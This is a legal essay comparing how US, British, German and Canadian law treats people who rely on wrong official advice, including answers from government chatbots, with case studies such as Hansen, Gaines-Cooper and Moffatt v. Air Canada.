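The majority accepted that a private insurer would probably have had to pay. But it held that the regulation bound the farmers even if they had never heard of it, and that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. Justice Robert Jackson replied that a farmer who read all the published regulations "would never get time to plant any crops".

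In the Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the claimant met every condition for a benefit except filing an application. In June 1974, Hansen asked a Social Security official whether she could get a benefit for mothers whose husbands had died. He said no, because she had been divorced when her husband died, but Congress had changed that rule a year and a half earlier. She left without applying and learned the following May that she was eligible. She then applied and received the maximum of 12 months' back payments, but not the earlier payments she would have received if she had applied at the interview.

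The official had also ignored an instruction in his agency's manual to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure. The majority held that the manual had no legal force and that Hansen could have corrected the mistake at any time by applying. Marshall dissented here too, arguing that people who do not know the law naturally believe the official whose job is to explain it.

*Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) concerned an overpayment. A non-profit provider of home health care asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments whether it could claim for staff whose wages another federal grant already covered. The insurer said yes several times, always orally. The advice was wrong, and the government demanded $71,480 back. The Supreme Court ruled for the government but refused to say that estoppel could never apply, citing people's interest in "some minimum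 standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government.

### What a claimant would have to prove

*Richmond* blocks claims for federal money that a statute does not allow. It leaves open claims about other things, such as citizenship, but *209. Estoppel*, an archived entry in the Justice Department's manual for civil cases, states that no Supreme Court decision has held the government estopped. A claimant must show at least that the government made a false statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it left them worse off.

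They may also have to prove "affirmative misconduct", which the court has mentioned repeatedly but never defined, though an honest mistake is not enough. In *Montana v. Kennedy* (1961), an American consular official had wrongly told a woman that she could not return to the United States while pregnant. Her son was born abroad and did not become a citizen, and the court held that the official's error fell far short of misconduct.

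With a transcript, a claimant could easily prove that a chatbot made a false statement, whereas Hansen had only her memory of a conversation. The chatbot's "No, you do not qualify" is also as definite as anything Hansen heard.

Reasonable reliance is harder to prove. In *Heckler*, the court trusted written advice more than spoken advice because writing makes the author think and lets others review the advice. A transcript is written, but no official thought about the answer before the user read it, and probably nobody will review it unless someone complains. The scripted answers of the Interactive Tax Assistant fit the court's reasoning much better, because officials write and approve them in advance. An ordinary user has one advantage over the health-care provider in *Heckler*, which the court expected to know the Medicare rules and to understand that the insurer could not settle doubtful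 points.

The claimant must also have suffered a kind of loss that counts. Having to repay money they should never have received does not normally count, even if they have already spent it, but missing a deadline for something they were entitled to might count.

Proving misconduct would probably be the greatest obstacle, since a random error in a generated answer looks like an honest mistake. The claim would be stronger if the operator knew that its chatbot often misstated a particular rule and left it online anyway. New York kept MyCity running for 22 months after reporters exposed its errors, but state law would govern most claims against a city. No American court appears to have decided a claim based on a government chatbot's answer. Many possible claims are for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and lawyers would advise against most of them because of *Richmond*.

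### Relief from tax penalties

Congress has created a few exceptions. Under section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, added in 1988, the IRS must cancel a penalty that results from its erroneous written advice, but the taxpayer still owes the tax. Section 6404 also lets the IRS cancel interest caused by its unreasonable errors, but only errors made after it has contacted the taxpayer in writing about the amount owed, so bad advice before filing does not qualify.

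Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman who pays tax at 22% that she may deduct $10,000. If the IRS finds the error, she owes $2,200 plus interest. The usual penalty for a careless return is 20% of the unpaid tax, or $440. Section 6404(f) could spare her only this penalty.

The IRS (1990) issued regulations on how to claim this relief, using Form 843, when written advice normally meant a letter. Neither type of automated tool clearly meets all the conditions:

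| Condition | Scripted tax tool | Generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was in writing | Met, if the taxpayer kept a copy | Met, if the taxpayer kept a copy |
| An IRS officer or employee gave it in an official capacity | Arguable, since officials wrote the text | Weak, since no official chose the words |
| It answered a specific written request | Doubtful, since the taxpayer only clicked on options | Probably met by a typed question |
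| The taxpayer reasonably relied on it | Depends partly on the warnings | Depends partly on the warnings |
| The penalty did not result from poor information from the taxpayer | Unclear if the options left out a relevant fact | Not met if the taxpayer left out a relevant fact |

A generated answer about someone's own deduction resembles a letter ruling, which the IRS staff manual's *32.3.1 Forms of Advice* describes as a written determination that applies tax law to a taxpayer's specific facts. But a letter ruling comes from IRS lawyers who have considered those facts. America.gov's tax answers have the further problem that they don't come from the IRS. The General Services Administration runs the site, and section 6404(f) covers only IRS advice.

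Many people expect more protection than this. When Cauble described taxpayers who had followed IRS guidance that was too favourable, 41% of her readers in one scenario and 48% in another thought the taxpayers would escape penalties. Whether such taxpayers have to pay at all depends on whether they are audited. Cauble cites an estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, so two people who followed the same wrong answer can face different risks of having to pay.

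### Conduct that an official called lawful

The constitutional guarantee of due process gives some protection to people whom the government punishes for doing what it said they could do. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had told the demonstrators where they could stand. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), it held that a company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river should have a chance to show that the government's regulations had misled it.

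Justice Byron White explained in *Richmond* why that company had a better case than the welder. The government may choose not to prosecute, so a court that stops a prosecution does not make anyone break the law. But paying the welder would have required officials to violate a statute.

Suppose an environmental agency's chatbot tells a small manufacturer that it needs no permit, and the government then prosecutes the manufacturer for operating without one. The manufacturer could argue that it relied on the agency's advice, and the transcript would be good evidence of what that advice was. Prosecutors would probably reply that a chatbot is not an official, and that a company able to hire a lawyer should have checked. The defence would be stronger if the agency enforced the permit rule itself and had presented the chatbot as reliable.

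The defence would not help with most of MyCity's errors. If a restaurant owner took a share of the waiters' tips on the chatbot's advice, the waiters could still sue to get their money back. They had no part in the conversation, and it would make little sense for them to lose their tips because of the city's mistake.

### What a disclaimer changes

Websites often require customers to accept "clickwrap" terms by clicking a button before using a service. Governments have adopted the idea for chatbots, with warnings such as MyCity's instruction to double-check its answers. The warning makes the user responsible for finding mistakes.

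A warning to check a chatbot's answers makes little legal difference to a claim for federal benefits, because the claim would fail under *Richmond* anyway. It does weaken the few protections people have left, which are estoppel in other cases, relief from tax penalties and the due-process defence. These all depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice, and a government lawyer could argue that nobody should rely on a chatbot that comes with a warning to check everything.

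The warnings are true, and they probably lead some people to check an answer. But a contract is a poor model for dealings with the state. Someone who dislikes a shop's terms can go to another shop, but only one agency administers a federal pension. People also seldom read such terms, and a user who could easily check the law would have less need to ask. Asking a question also hardly seems like agreeing to bear the losses from the government's errors.

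A more useful warning would tell people what to do next. The manual that Hansen's official ignored had a good instruction, which was to recommend a written application to anyone in doubt. A chatbot could add to every answer about eligibility that it cannot refuse a claim and that only an application leads to an official decision. The agency would then have to handle some hopeless applications.

### Two women, one rule and two answers

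Suppose Anna and Beth have the same legally relevant facts and both qualify for a benefit of $1,000 a month. As in Hansen's day, the agency pays only those who apply and backdates payments by no more than 12 months. Both women ask the same generative chatbot whether they qualify. It tells Anna that she does, and she applies that day. It tells Beth that she does not because she is divorced, so she does not apply.

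Beth learns the truth three years later and applies. She gets 12 months of back payments and loses the other 24, or $24,000. Anna has lost nothing. The results are very different if the rule excludes both of them:

| | Told "you qualify" | Told "you do not qualify" |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the benefit | Applies and receives every payment | Loses $24,000 and has no decision until she applies |
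| Not entitled | Receives a refusal that she can appeal, or payments that she may have to return | Loses nothing |

Wrongly telling Anna that she qualifies can still harm her, for instance if she gives up her job because she expects the benefit. But she will usually apply, and an official will then look at her case. If Beth is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify, she doesn't apply, so no official gets the chance to correct the mistake.

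The usual legal protections, such as notice, reasons and a hearing, begin when an agency makes a decision, and Beth has no refusal letter to appeal. Hansen could go to court only because she discovered the mistake, applied and then challenged the date from which the agency paid her. If Beth never discovers the mistake, her case will not appear in the agency's figures on refusals or appeals.

Congress dealt with this problem for some benefits in 1989, after Hansen lost. If an officer or employee of the Social Security Administration gives someone wrong information about their eligibility and they fail to apply as a result, the agency must treat them as having applied on the day of the mistake, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. This rule would give Beth her $24,000 if an employee had misinformed her by telephone.

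She would have more trouble if the advice came from a chatbot. She would have to show what it told her and when, although the same question might now produce a correct answer. She would also have to persuade the agency that software counts as an officer or employee. If she had used America.gov, she could establish both and still fail, because the site belongs to a different agency. Richmond met a similar objection when he relied on the Navy for advice about an OPM rule. A government that combines thousands of websites into one could at least treat that site's answers as coming from the agency responsible for the rule.

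### Liability or embarrassment

Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies stand by any statement their tool makes identically to all users. This suits a scripted tool, but it would rarely cover a generative chatbot. They also propose a defence against tax penalties, which would work for both and would cost the Treasury little, because taxpayers would still owe the correct tax.

Generated answers make the penalty defence easier to abuse. A taxpayer could ask the same question ten times, save the one favourable reply and claim to have relied on it. The IRS would need the whole record of the conversations to tell this taxpayer from an honest one. The defence also doesn't help people whom a chatbot wrongly discourages from claiming a deduction. According to Cauble, they cannot get more time to correct a return on the grounds that they relied on IRS guidance.

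In *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, Zelenak, a tax law professor at Duke University, doubts that legal liability is what restrains agencies. He agrees that taxpayers cannot hold the IRS to informal guidance under current law, but he argues that officials' real fear is public humiliation. If ChatGPT gave an absurd answer about tax, few people would think much less of OpenAI, but nobody would forgive the IRS for the same answer. He also argues that the lack of legal protection matters little for the great majority of answers if they are correct.

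In 2025, Zelenak concluded that there was practically no chance that a risk-averse federal agency would offer the public a generative chatbot, given the technology of the time. America.gov opened the next year. His account of the IRS may still be right, because the technology had improved by then and the project came from a White House team rather than a cautious tax agency. But fear of embarrassment clearly does not restrain every part of government.

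It also works better for obvious errors than for subtle ones. MyCity's answer about rat-bitten cheese made news because anyone could see it was wrong. Beth's answer is polite and plausible, so only someone who knows the rule on divorce would notice the mistake. An embarrassed operator may also choose the easiest response, as New York did when it strengthened its disclaimer and left the chatbot online.

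## Wrong advice in Britain, Germany and Canada: when a person may hold the authority to it

American courts almost never make the federal government stand by wrong advice. British courts occasionally hold an authority to a clear promise if breaking it would be very unfair. German social law provides for undoing the harm from bad advice where an official can lawfully do so. A Canadian tribunal has ordered an airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but no court in these countries appears to have ruled on a government chatbot.

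### A clear promise and full disclosure

In Britain, someone who received an official assurance may claim a legitimate expectation. The leading tax case is *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990). Investors in index-linked bonds believed that the Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, had agreed to tax part of their return as capital gain rather than income. They lost because the Revenue had not promised this clearly enough. Lord Justice Bingham held that a promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The case summary *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn* also quotes him as saying that fairness "is not a one-way street", so the authority can expect openness from the citizen too.

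*The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (Mitchell, 2018) lists four requirements of openness for taxpayers who want a ruling. They must give full details of the transaction, identify the ruling they want, make plain that they want a fully considered one, and explain how they will use it.

Taxpayers who do all this can still lose, because they must also show that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC at first agreed that two waste companies could reclaim landfill tax on waste they had used to line their pits, then changed its mind. In *Veolia* (2016), the High Court held that this was disappointing for the companies but not unfair enough. Veolia had acted on HMRC's statements, but what it lost by doing so was small compared with the tax. A taxpayer can have a legitimate expectation without having acted on it, but Mitchell thinks such a taxpayer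 would win only in an exceptional case.

Unilever did win its case in 1996. The Revenue had accepted Unilever's late claims for losses for some 20 years, then refused one without warning. One judge distinguished conduct that was merely "a bit rich" from conduct too outrageous for a court to allow.

### A simplified booklet, read as a whole

*Gaines-Cooper* (2011) is closer to the problem of chatbots because it concerned an official simplification of difficult law. No statute defined when a person was resident in Britain for tax, and the court decisions were hard to apply. The Revenue therefore published a booklet, IR20, in several versions between 1973 and 2009. According to the booklet, people who left the country permanently or for at least three years would count as non-resident if their visits averaged less than 91 days a year.

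Robert Gaines-Cooper bought a house in the Seychelles in 1975 and ran businesses in several countries. He spent about three months a year in Britain, where he kept a house and where his wife and son lived in term time. Two other men, Davies and James, had moved to Brussels for work but kept their homes in Swansea, as Spinney (2011) recounts in *Case Comment*. All three argued that the booklet promised a more generous test than the courts applied. HMRC answered that the men also had to make a distinct break with Britain, a condition not stated explicitly in the paragraphs they relied on.

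The Supreme Court ruled for HMRC by four votes to one. Lord Wilson read the booklet as a whole, including its opening statements that the guidance was general and that each decision depended on the facts. He thought an "ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer" would understand from words such as "leave", "visits" and "usual residence" that a distinct break was necessary. According to the law report *R (Davies & anr) v HMRC; R (Gaines-Cooper) v HMRC* (WTLR, 2012), he thought the main paragraphs were poorly drafted, but this did not help the taxpayers. If the booklet did not convey the need for a break, it was too unclear to have any legal effect.

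HMRC conceded that if IR20 had clearly set out the generous test, people who met it could have held HMRC to it, even though it differed from the ordinary law. A clear but wrong explanation therefore creates more legal risk for an authority than a muddled one. Blank and Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for plain, confident answers that leave out exceptions. Such an answer would give a British reader a better claim than a careful one full of conditions.

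### When an authority may break its promise

In the most famous successful claim, a health authority had promised Miss Coughlan, who was severely disabled, that a nursing home called Mardon House would be her home for life. It later decided the home had become uneconomic and proposed to close it, as Disability Rights UK's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* explains. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that the authority could break its promise only if an overriding public interest required it, and that judges could decide whether one did. The authority had shown no such interest, according to the Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*.

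Courts have since treated a promise to one person or a small group as harder to break than a general policy. This would help a chatbot user, because the answer went only to her. HMRC might reply that the same chatbot had misled thousands of others and honouring every answer would be expensive. But the judge in *Veolia* held that the amount of tax at stake cannot by itself justify breaking a promise.

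The health authority could lawfully have kept Mardon House open, whereas HMRC has a duty to collect the tax that Parliament has imposed. That duty was decisive in the Upper Tribunal's *MWL International Ltd & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). In 1993 a tax inspector met the founder of a family business and agreed to treat its cars as "pooled", which exempted them from national insurance contributions. The statute requires any private use of a pooled car to be "merely incidental" to its business use. The inspector instead accepted it as enough that each driver owned another car. A compliance officer at the meeting objected that the company needed to record its journeys, but the inspector overruled him.

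More than twenty years later, HMRC decided that the business owed contributions for 2015 to 2020 on twelve cars. The Upper Tribunal ruled against the companies, holding that estoppel could not stop HMRC from applying a condition that it had no power to contract out of. It also held that tribunals had no power to consider legitimate expectation in this type of appeal, though they may in some others, such as certain VAT cases.

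The tribunal would have rejected that claim anyway. Someone can own a second car and still use the company's Mercedes for every private trip, so meeting the inspector's condition did not show that the statutory one was met. Replacing one with the other is the same kind of error as writing "pension" for "total income". The companies had also had the exemption for more than ten years, which made it less unfair for HMRC to end it.

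### HMRC's tests, applied to two chatbot answers

By default, HMRC does not consider itself bound by wrong advice, according to *ADML1200* in its staff manual. It makes exceptions if a case meets all six tests in *ADML1300*, which describes them as "stretching". The table applies these tests to two of the answers that GOV.UK Chat gave LITRG. One user is the pensioner with £3,000 of savings interest. The other is a landlord who reads that no capital gains tax is due and gives his sister the rental house with the £100,000 gain.

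| HMRC's test | Winter fuel payment | Gift of a house |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for fully considered advice and said what it was for | No | No |
| Gave all the relevant information | No, she left out the interest | Partly, since he did not mention the gain or how he had used the house |
| Received a clear, unqualified answer | Doubtful, because a caveat followed | Probably, apart from the general terms of use |
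| Acted on the answer | Perhaps, by not opting out | Yes, if he would otherwise have kept the house |
| Would suffer a real loss | Hardly, since she repays money she was not due to keep | Yes, a tax bill of up to about £23,000 |
| Would suffer unfairness amounting to an abuse of power | Very unlikely | Uncertain |

The landlord has a much stronger case, but he fails the first test, as would almost everyone who uses a chatbot, because a system that replies in about ten seconds cannot give a fully considered ruling.

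He might do better to argue that the answer was published guidance. Readers of IR20 did not have to disclose anything to the Revenue before relying on it. HMRC's six tests apply only to advice on one person's affairs, whether in writing, face to face or by telephone, and HMRC instructs staff in *ADML1100* to refer complaints about misleading published guidance to a technical team. GOV.UK Chat falls between published guidance and individual advice, because it applies the guidance to one person's question. It also belongs to the Government Digital Service, so HMRC could object that it never made the statement.

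HMRC's public statement is somewhat broader than the manual. Needham (2025), in *When HMRC Gives Wrong Advice*, counts webpages, webchat and social media messages as forms of HMRC advice. HMRC accepts that it may be bound by wrong advice if the taxpayer could reasonably expect to rely on that advice and departing from it would be very unfair. Taxpayers used to have more protection. Until 2009, a business that had received a clear written ruling on VAT from an officer who knew the full facts owed tax on the correct basis only from the day it learned of the mistake. HMRC replaced that concession with a statement of practice, which it withdrew in 2012.

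Even a successful claim lets a person rely on the wrong advice only for the past. HMRC's *ADML2000* instructs staff to tell the customer the correct rule and when to start applying it, normally the date HMRC pointed out the error.

### What the user left out

The duty to disclose fits badly with a service that discourages disclosure. GOV.UK Chat's terms forbid personal data, and HMRC tells users of its digital assistant not to include personal information. But people can usually leave out their names and addresses without weakening a claim. In *Veolia*, the court asked whether any omission by the taxpayers had led HMRC to give a ruling it would not otherwise have given. Leaving out a name would not change an answer about winter fuel payments, but leaving out £3,000 of interest would.

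The harder problem is that she did not know the interest mattered. The four duties in *MFK* suit a company whose advisers know which facts affect the tax, but a pensioner often asks because she doesn't know. A competent official would have asked about her other income. A court could reasonably take into account that the chatbot did not ask, but existing law makes her responsible for disclosing it.

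### A caveat in the third sentence

Suppose the answer begins with a firm "no" and tells her two sentences later to check whether her income is over the threshold. Under *Gaines-Cooper*, a court would read the whole answer, and the caveat would probably defeat her claim, because it makes the promise either qualified or, if it contradicts the "no", ambiguous. The fact that she stopped reading at the first line would not help her much in court.

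She could argue that a judge should expect less from a pensioner reading an answer on her phone than from an "ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer" with a booklet and an accountant. Her argument is stronger if the condition appears only on a page linked from the answer. IR20 was one document, and its readers could be expected to read all of it. If a court treated every linked page as part of the answer, hardly any answer from GOV.UK Chat could count as clear, because the guidance behind it nearly always contains conditions.

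### A general disclaimer

A general disclaimer is a weaker defence than a caveat about the specific point in question. Taxation's *Help yourself* (2021) quoted GOV.UK's general terms, which did not guarantee that information was accurate or complete and stated, "We do not publish advice on GOV.UK." HMRC nevertheless accepts that its webpages may sometimes bind it, which suggests that such terms do not always defeat a claim.

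But the warning would still count against the user. Lord Wilson gave weight to the general statements at the front of IR20, and the terms of GOV.UK Chat go further by making users responsible for checking its answers. On its campaign page *Spotting bad tax advice online*, HMRC also tells the public not to rely on AI without checking GOV.UK guidance. The page is about AI tools in general, but a government lawyer would certainly quote it. A disclaimer seems most likely to succeed where the user could easily have checked the answer, and least likely where the answer was unqualified, specific and hard for a lay person to verify, like the one about the sister's house.

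### Why the transcript matters

Everyone in the *Gaines-Cooper* case could produce the same booklet, and the judges could argue about what its paragraphs meant. A chatbot user has to prove what her own answer said, because the chatbot worded other people's answers differently.

Cases about telephone advice suggest how such claims will go. Mr Kirkman appealed against a tax penalty, saying HMRC had told him he did not need to take the step he was later penalised for missing. According to BKL's *Are we mad?*, this would normally be a reasonable excuse, but he lost because he could not give the date of the call. *If you call HMRC keep notes* reports another case, in which a court held it against a taxpayer that he had not taken notes of a call. Tax Adviser discusses a case that went better for the taxpayer, *Beardwood* (2018), in which a tribunal lifted a penalty from someone who had followed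 wrong official guidance. The founder in *MWL* had no record of his 1993 meeting, and managed without one only because HMRC did not challenge his account of it.

The accountancy body ICAEW mentions printouts of webchats as evidence in *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023). A useful copy would show the date and the whole conversation, including what the user disclosed, perhaps several questions earlier, and any caveat that followed the favourable sentence.

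The government may delete its own copy of the conversation before the person needs it. GDS keeps conversations for 12 months, but HMRC normally has at least four years from the end of the tax year to assess unpaid tax. If the landlord asked his question in May 2026, GDS would delete its copy in May 2027, and HMRC could still send him a bill in April 2031.

Anyone who wants firmer protection can apply to HMRC for a written clearance. HMRC usually replies within 28 days, and the customer can rely on the reply if the facts in the application were accurate and complete and the transaction goes ahead as described. But HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* (2026) limits clearances to cases of genuine uncertainty about the law and excludes requests for mere confirmation. The law on winter fuel payments is clear, so HMRC would send the pensioner back to the online guidance that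 the chatbot misworded. Since August 2026 the page has also stated that a clearance protects only the customer who received it.

### Germany: restoring the position

German social law has a remedy that does not depend on a promise. The Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht) developed the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, or social-law claim to restoration, without a statute that expressly creates it. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, describes its aim as an official act that brings about the lawful situation that would have existed if the agency had advised properly. A claimant has to establish five things:

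1. The agency had a duty to advise. Section 14 of the first book of the Social Code gives everyone a right to advice about their rights and duties under the code. Depending on the case, an agency may have to offer advice that nobody asked for, such as a reminder to apply for a benefit.
2. The agency breached this duty by giving wrong or incomplete advice, or none. The claimant need not show that any official was careless.
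3. The breach caused the person to act differently, for instance by not applying.
4. The person lost a benefit or another social right as a result.
5. The agency can put this right by an act that the law permits.

The Federal Social Court's *Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2011) shows how broadly the first two steps apply. A jobcentre breached its duty by not telling a claimant that he had to reapply for unemployment benefit when the approved period ended. It had told him nothing false, and in Britain its silence would not have amounted to a promise. The usual remedy is to treat the person as having applied on time.

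In *Bayerisches Landeserziehungsgeld für türkische Mutter* (Bundessozialgericht, 2006), a Turkish mother had not applied for Bavaria's child-raising allowance because the law and official practice at the time excluded Turkish citizens, which conflicted with European law. The court held that she could have a claim to restoration because the authority had misinformed her, even though its officials had presumably only described the practice they knew. But an agency does not have to foresee a change in the law that nobody could yet have known about. HVBG's *Sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch* (1997) covers such a case, in which a negative answer was right when given and Parliament later changed the law.

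The fifth step excludes many claims. According to a court headnote published by Haufe, nobody can use the claim to obtain something the law does not provide for, though the headnote also describes giving correct information as a duty central to social security. The agency cannot repair some losses. German employees have a tax class, which affects their take-home pay and can therefore affect benefits based on it. If an employment office fails to tell someone to change tax class in time, it cannot later treat the change as having taken place, according to a ruling reproduced by DGUV, the association of German accident insurers. The person would have to sue for damages under section 839 of the Civil Code, which requires fault. *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, lists both remedies.

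Back payments are also limited. According to DGUV, the Federal Social Court ruled in 2014 that the code's general four-year limit applies to these claims, and some benefits have a shorter limit. Beth applied three years late because of a chatbot's wrong "no", so under the four-year limit she could recover all of the $24,000 she lost under the American rule.

This claim would suit many errors in generated advice, because it covers incomplete answers as well as false ones. If a chatbot left out a deadline when answering a woman who asked in halting German, she would not have to show that the answer was clear or that she had asked for a considered ruling. She would still need a transcript to prove the omission, and she would have to show that the agency was responsible for the chatbot. German courts can attribute another body's breach to an agency if the two work together on the same task. In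 Bundessozialgericht (2021), a long-term care fund denied that it had this relationship with a hospital that had failed to inform a patient. A benefits office might raise the same objection about a chatbot run by a digital ministry.

### A written assurance under section 38

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act also covers promises. Under section 38, an authority can give an assurance that it will later issue, or not issue, a particular administrative decision. The assurance is valid only if the competent authority gives it in writing, and it stops being binding if the facts or the law change so much that the authority would not have given it. The act does not apply to most social benefits, but section 34 of the tenth book of the Social Code contains a similar rule.

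A chatbot that explains guidance ordinarily gives information, such as "You qualify for housing benefit", rather than an assurance, such as "We will grant you housing benefit from 1 March". Even if it generated the second sentence, the authority could reply that no official with the power to decide had made a commitment, and that a chat message did not meet the requirement of writing. Section 38 therefore gives strong protection to a few deliberate promises, while the restoration claim protects the much larger number of people who simply received bad advice.

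### Canada: an airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's reply included a link to another page of the website, which gave the correct rule.

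Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal found a duty of care because Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the website against another. In *Gaines-Cooper*, by contrast,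 readers had to consider all parts of the booklet together.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost at a bereavement fare of $380 each plus taxes and charges. The tribunal appears to have made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. By its own method, the damages should have been $670.88.

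### Why *Moffatt* carries little weight against a state

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It decided this case on written evidence, with Moffatt unrepresented and an employee acting for Air Canada. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked or provide the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. In an email discussion among private-law specialists, archived as *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Enman-Beech, 2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Other participants thought the result was plainly right.

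A disclaimer might be an important part of a stronger defence. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the English case that established liability for careless statements, a bank wrongly vouched for a client's finances, but the claim failed because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". One participant in the email discussion pointed out that English consumer law now restricts such terms, but the rules he cited are mostly written for purchases.

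The duty of care is also harder to establish against a government. Air Canada owed one because it was selling Moffatt a ticket, whereas a benefits office has no commercial relationship with an applicant. A court would have to decide whether the statute allowed for a private duty, and Canadian courts protect core policy decisions from negligence claims. Air Canada could also comply with the ruling without breaking the law, because an airline may discount its seats as it likes, whereas a tax authority cannot waive a tax in the same way.

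*Moffatt* is more persuasive on a narrower point. A government that puts a chatbot on its official website would find it hard to argue that the chatbot, not the government, made its statements.

### The promise, the position and the money

The British, German and Canadian claims protect different things, so the same wrong answer can lead to different results:

| Claim | What it protects | Person wrongly told "yes" | Person wrongly told "no" |
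|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate expectation | The promise | May hold the authority to it in an exceptional case | Usually has no promise to enforce |
| German restoration claim | The position she would have been in | Cannot get a benefit that the law excludes | May count as having applied on time |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The money she lost | May get damages if she would have acted differently | May get damages if the authority owed her a duty of care |

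Legitimate expectation is most useful to people whom an authority wrongly favoured, such as the landlord. It would do little for Beth, because she was told "no" and wants the benefit that the law gives her. The German claim would help Beth but not the landlord, because it belongs to social law and could not cancel a tax that he lawfully owes. It would not have helped Charles Richmond either, because no official act could undo the overtime he had already worked.

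Damages are in theory the most flexible remedy, because a court can award them without ordering an official to depart from a statute. But they are also the hardest remedy to win against a state, and few people would hire a lawyer over a sum as small as a winter fuel payment.

### Complaints and ombudsmen

In Britain, a complaint is usually more realistic than a lawsuit. Needham describes judicial review, the court procedure for claiming a legitimate expectation against HMRC, as "ruinously costly". A taxpayer can complain first to HMRC and then to the Adjudicator, who reviews HMRC's handling of complaints. After that, an MP can refer the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration and can recommend compensation. People who were wrongly told "no" can use this route without having to prove that the answer was a clear promise.

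The ombudsman cannot order a department to pay. In March 2024 it recommended paying between £1,000 and £2,950 to each woman affected by the Department for Work and Pensions' delay in writing to women about changes to their State Pension age. In December 2024 the government announced that it would not pay.

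## Equal treatment when one person gets a better answer: Gallaher v. Competition and Markets Authority

Suppose two people in the same legal position ask a government chatbot the same question. One gets a mistaken answer in her favour, which the authority honours, while the other gets the correct answer and has to pay. British law gives him little basis for complaint, though he may feel cheated. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), usually called *Gallaher*, in which a regulator repaid a fine to a company it had misinformed but refused to repay others it had not misinformed.

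### A question about appeals

In 2003 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition regulator, began to investigate price-fixing in the tobacco market. In April 2008 it sent its allegations to 13 companies and offered lower fines to those that co-operated. Six companies, including the cigarette maker Gallaher and the retailers Somerfield and TM Retail, accepted the offer and admitted taking part. Each could still appeal against the final decision, but the OFT could then ask the tribunal for a higher fine.

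At a meeting in July 2008, TM Retail asked the OFT what would happen if it did not appeal and another company appealed and won. An OFT official replied that TM Retail would benefit too. This was wrong, because a successful appeal changes the outcome only for the company that brings it. Lord Briggs, one of the judges, thought the OFT had meant to describe the law and had not considered the point properly. Two other companies later asked much the same question and got non-committal replies. Gallaher and Somerfield did not ask, and nobody told them about the assurance.

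The OFT issued its decision in 2010. Six companies appealed, and all six won in December 2011. TM Retail, which had not appealed, reminded the OFT of its assurance and got back its fine of £2,668,991, with £250,000 towards interest and costs. Gallaher and Somerfield had not appealed either, but when they asked for their money back, the OFT refused.

### Why Gallaher and Somerfield lost

The High Court rejected their claim, the Court of Appeal ordered the OFT to repay them, and all five Supreme Court judges reversed that order. Lord Carnwath held that British administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment. Consistency is "generally desirable", but a claimant has to show that the difference in treatment was irrational, broke a legitimate expectation, or was unlawful on another ordinary ground of review. His example of an irrational difference was a wages order that let farmers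 pay harvest workers, except mushroom pickers, less than the standard minimum. Nobody could give a good reason for the exception.

The OFT had told the companies that it would treat them equally, and Lord Carnwath accepted that it had a duty to do so during the negotiations. But a breach in 2008 did not entitle Gallaher and Somerfield to a refund in 2012, because by then their position differed from TM Retail's. TM Retail claimed to have relied on the OFT's assurance when it decided not to appeal. The tribunal would probably have let it appeal late, and the appeal would have succeeded. Gallaher and Somerfield had chosen the discount knowing that others might appeal successfully. Lord Sumption thought that the OFT's mistake was giving TM Retail the assurance, not withholding it from the others, and that a refund would have been a windfall for them.

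Briggs set out the three options the OFT had in 2012. It could break its promise to TM Retail, pay everyone, or pay only TM Retail. Each was unattractive, and he held that the choice was the regulator's to make as long as the decision was lawful and rational.

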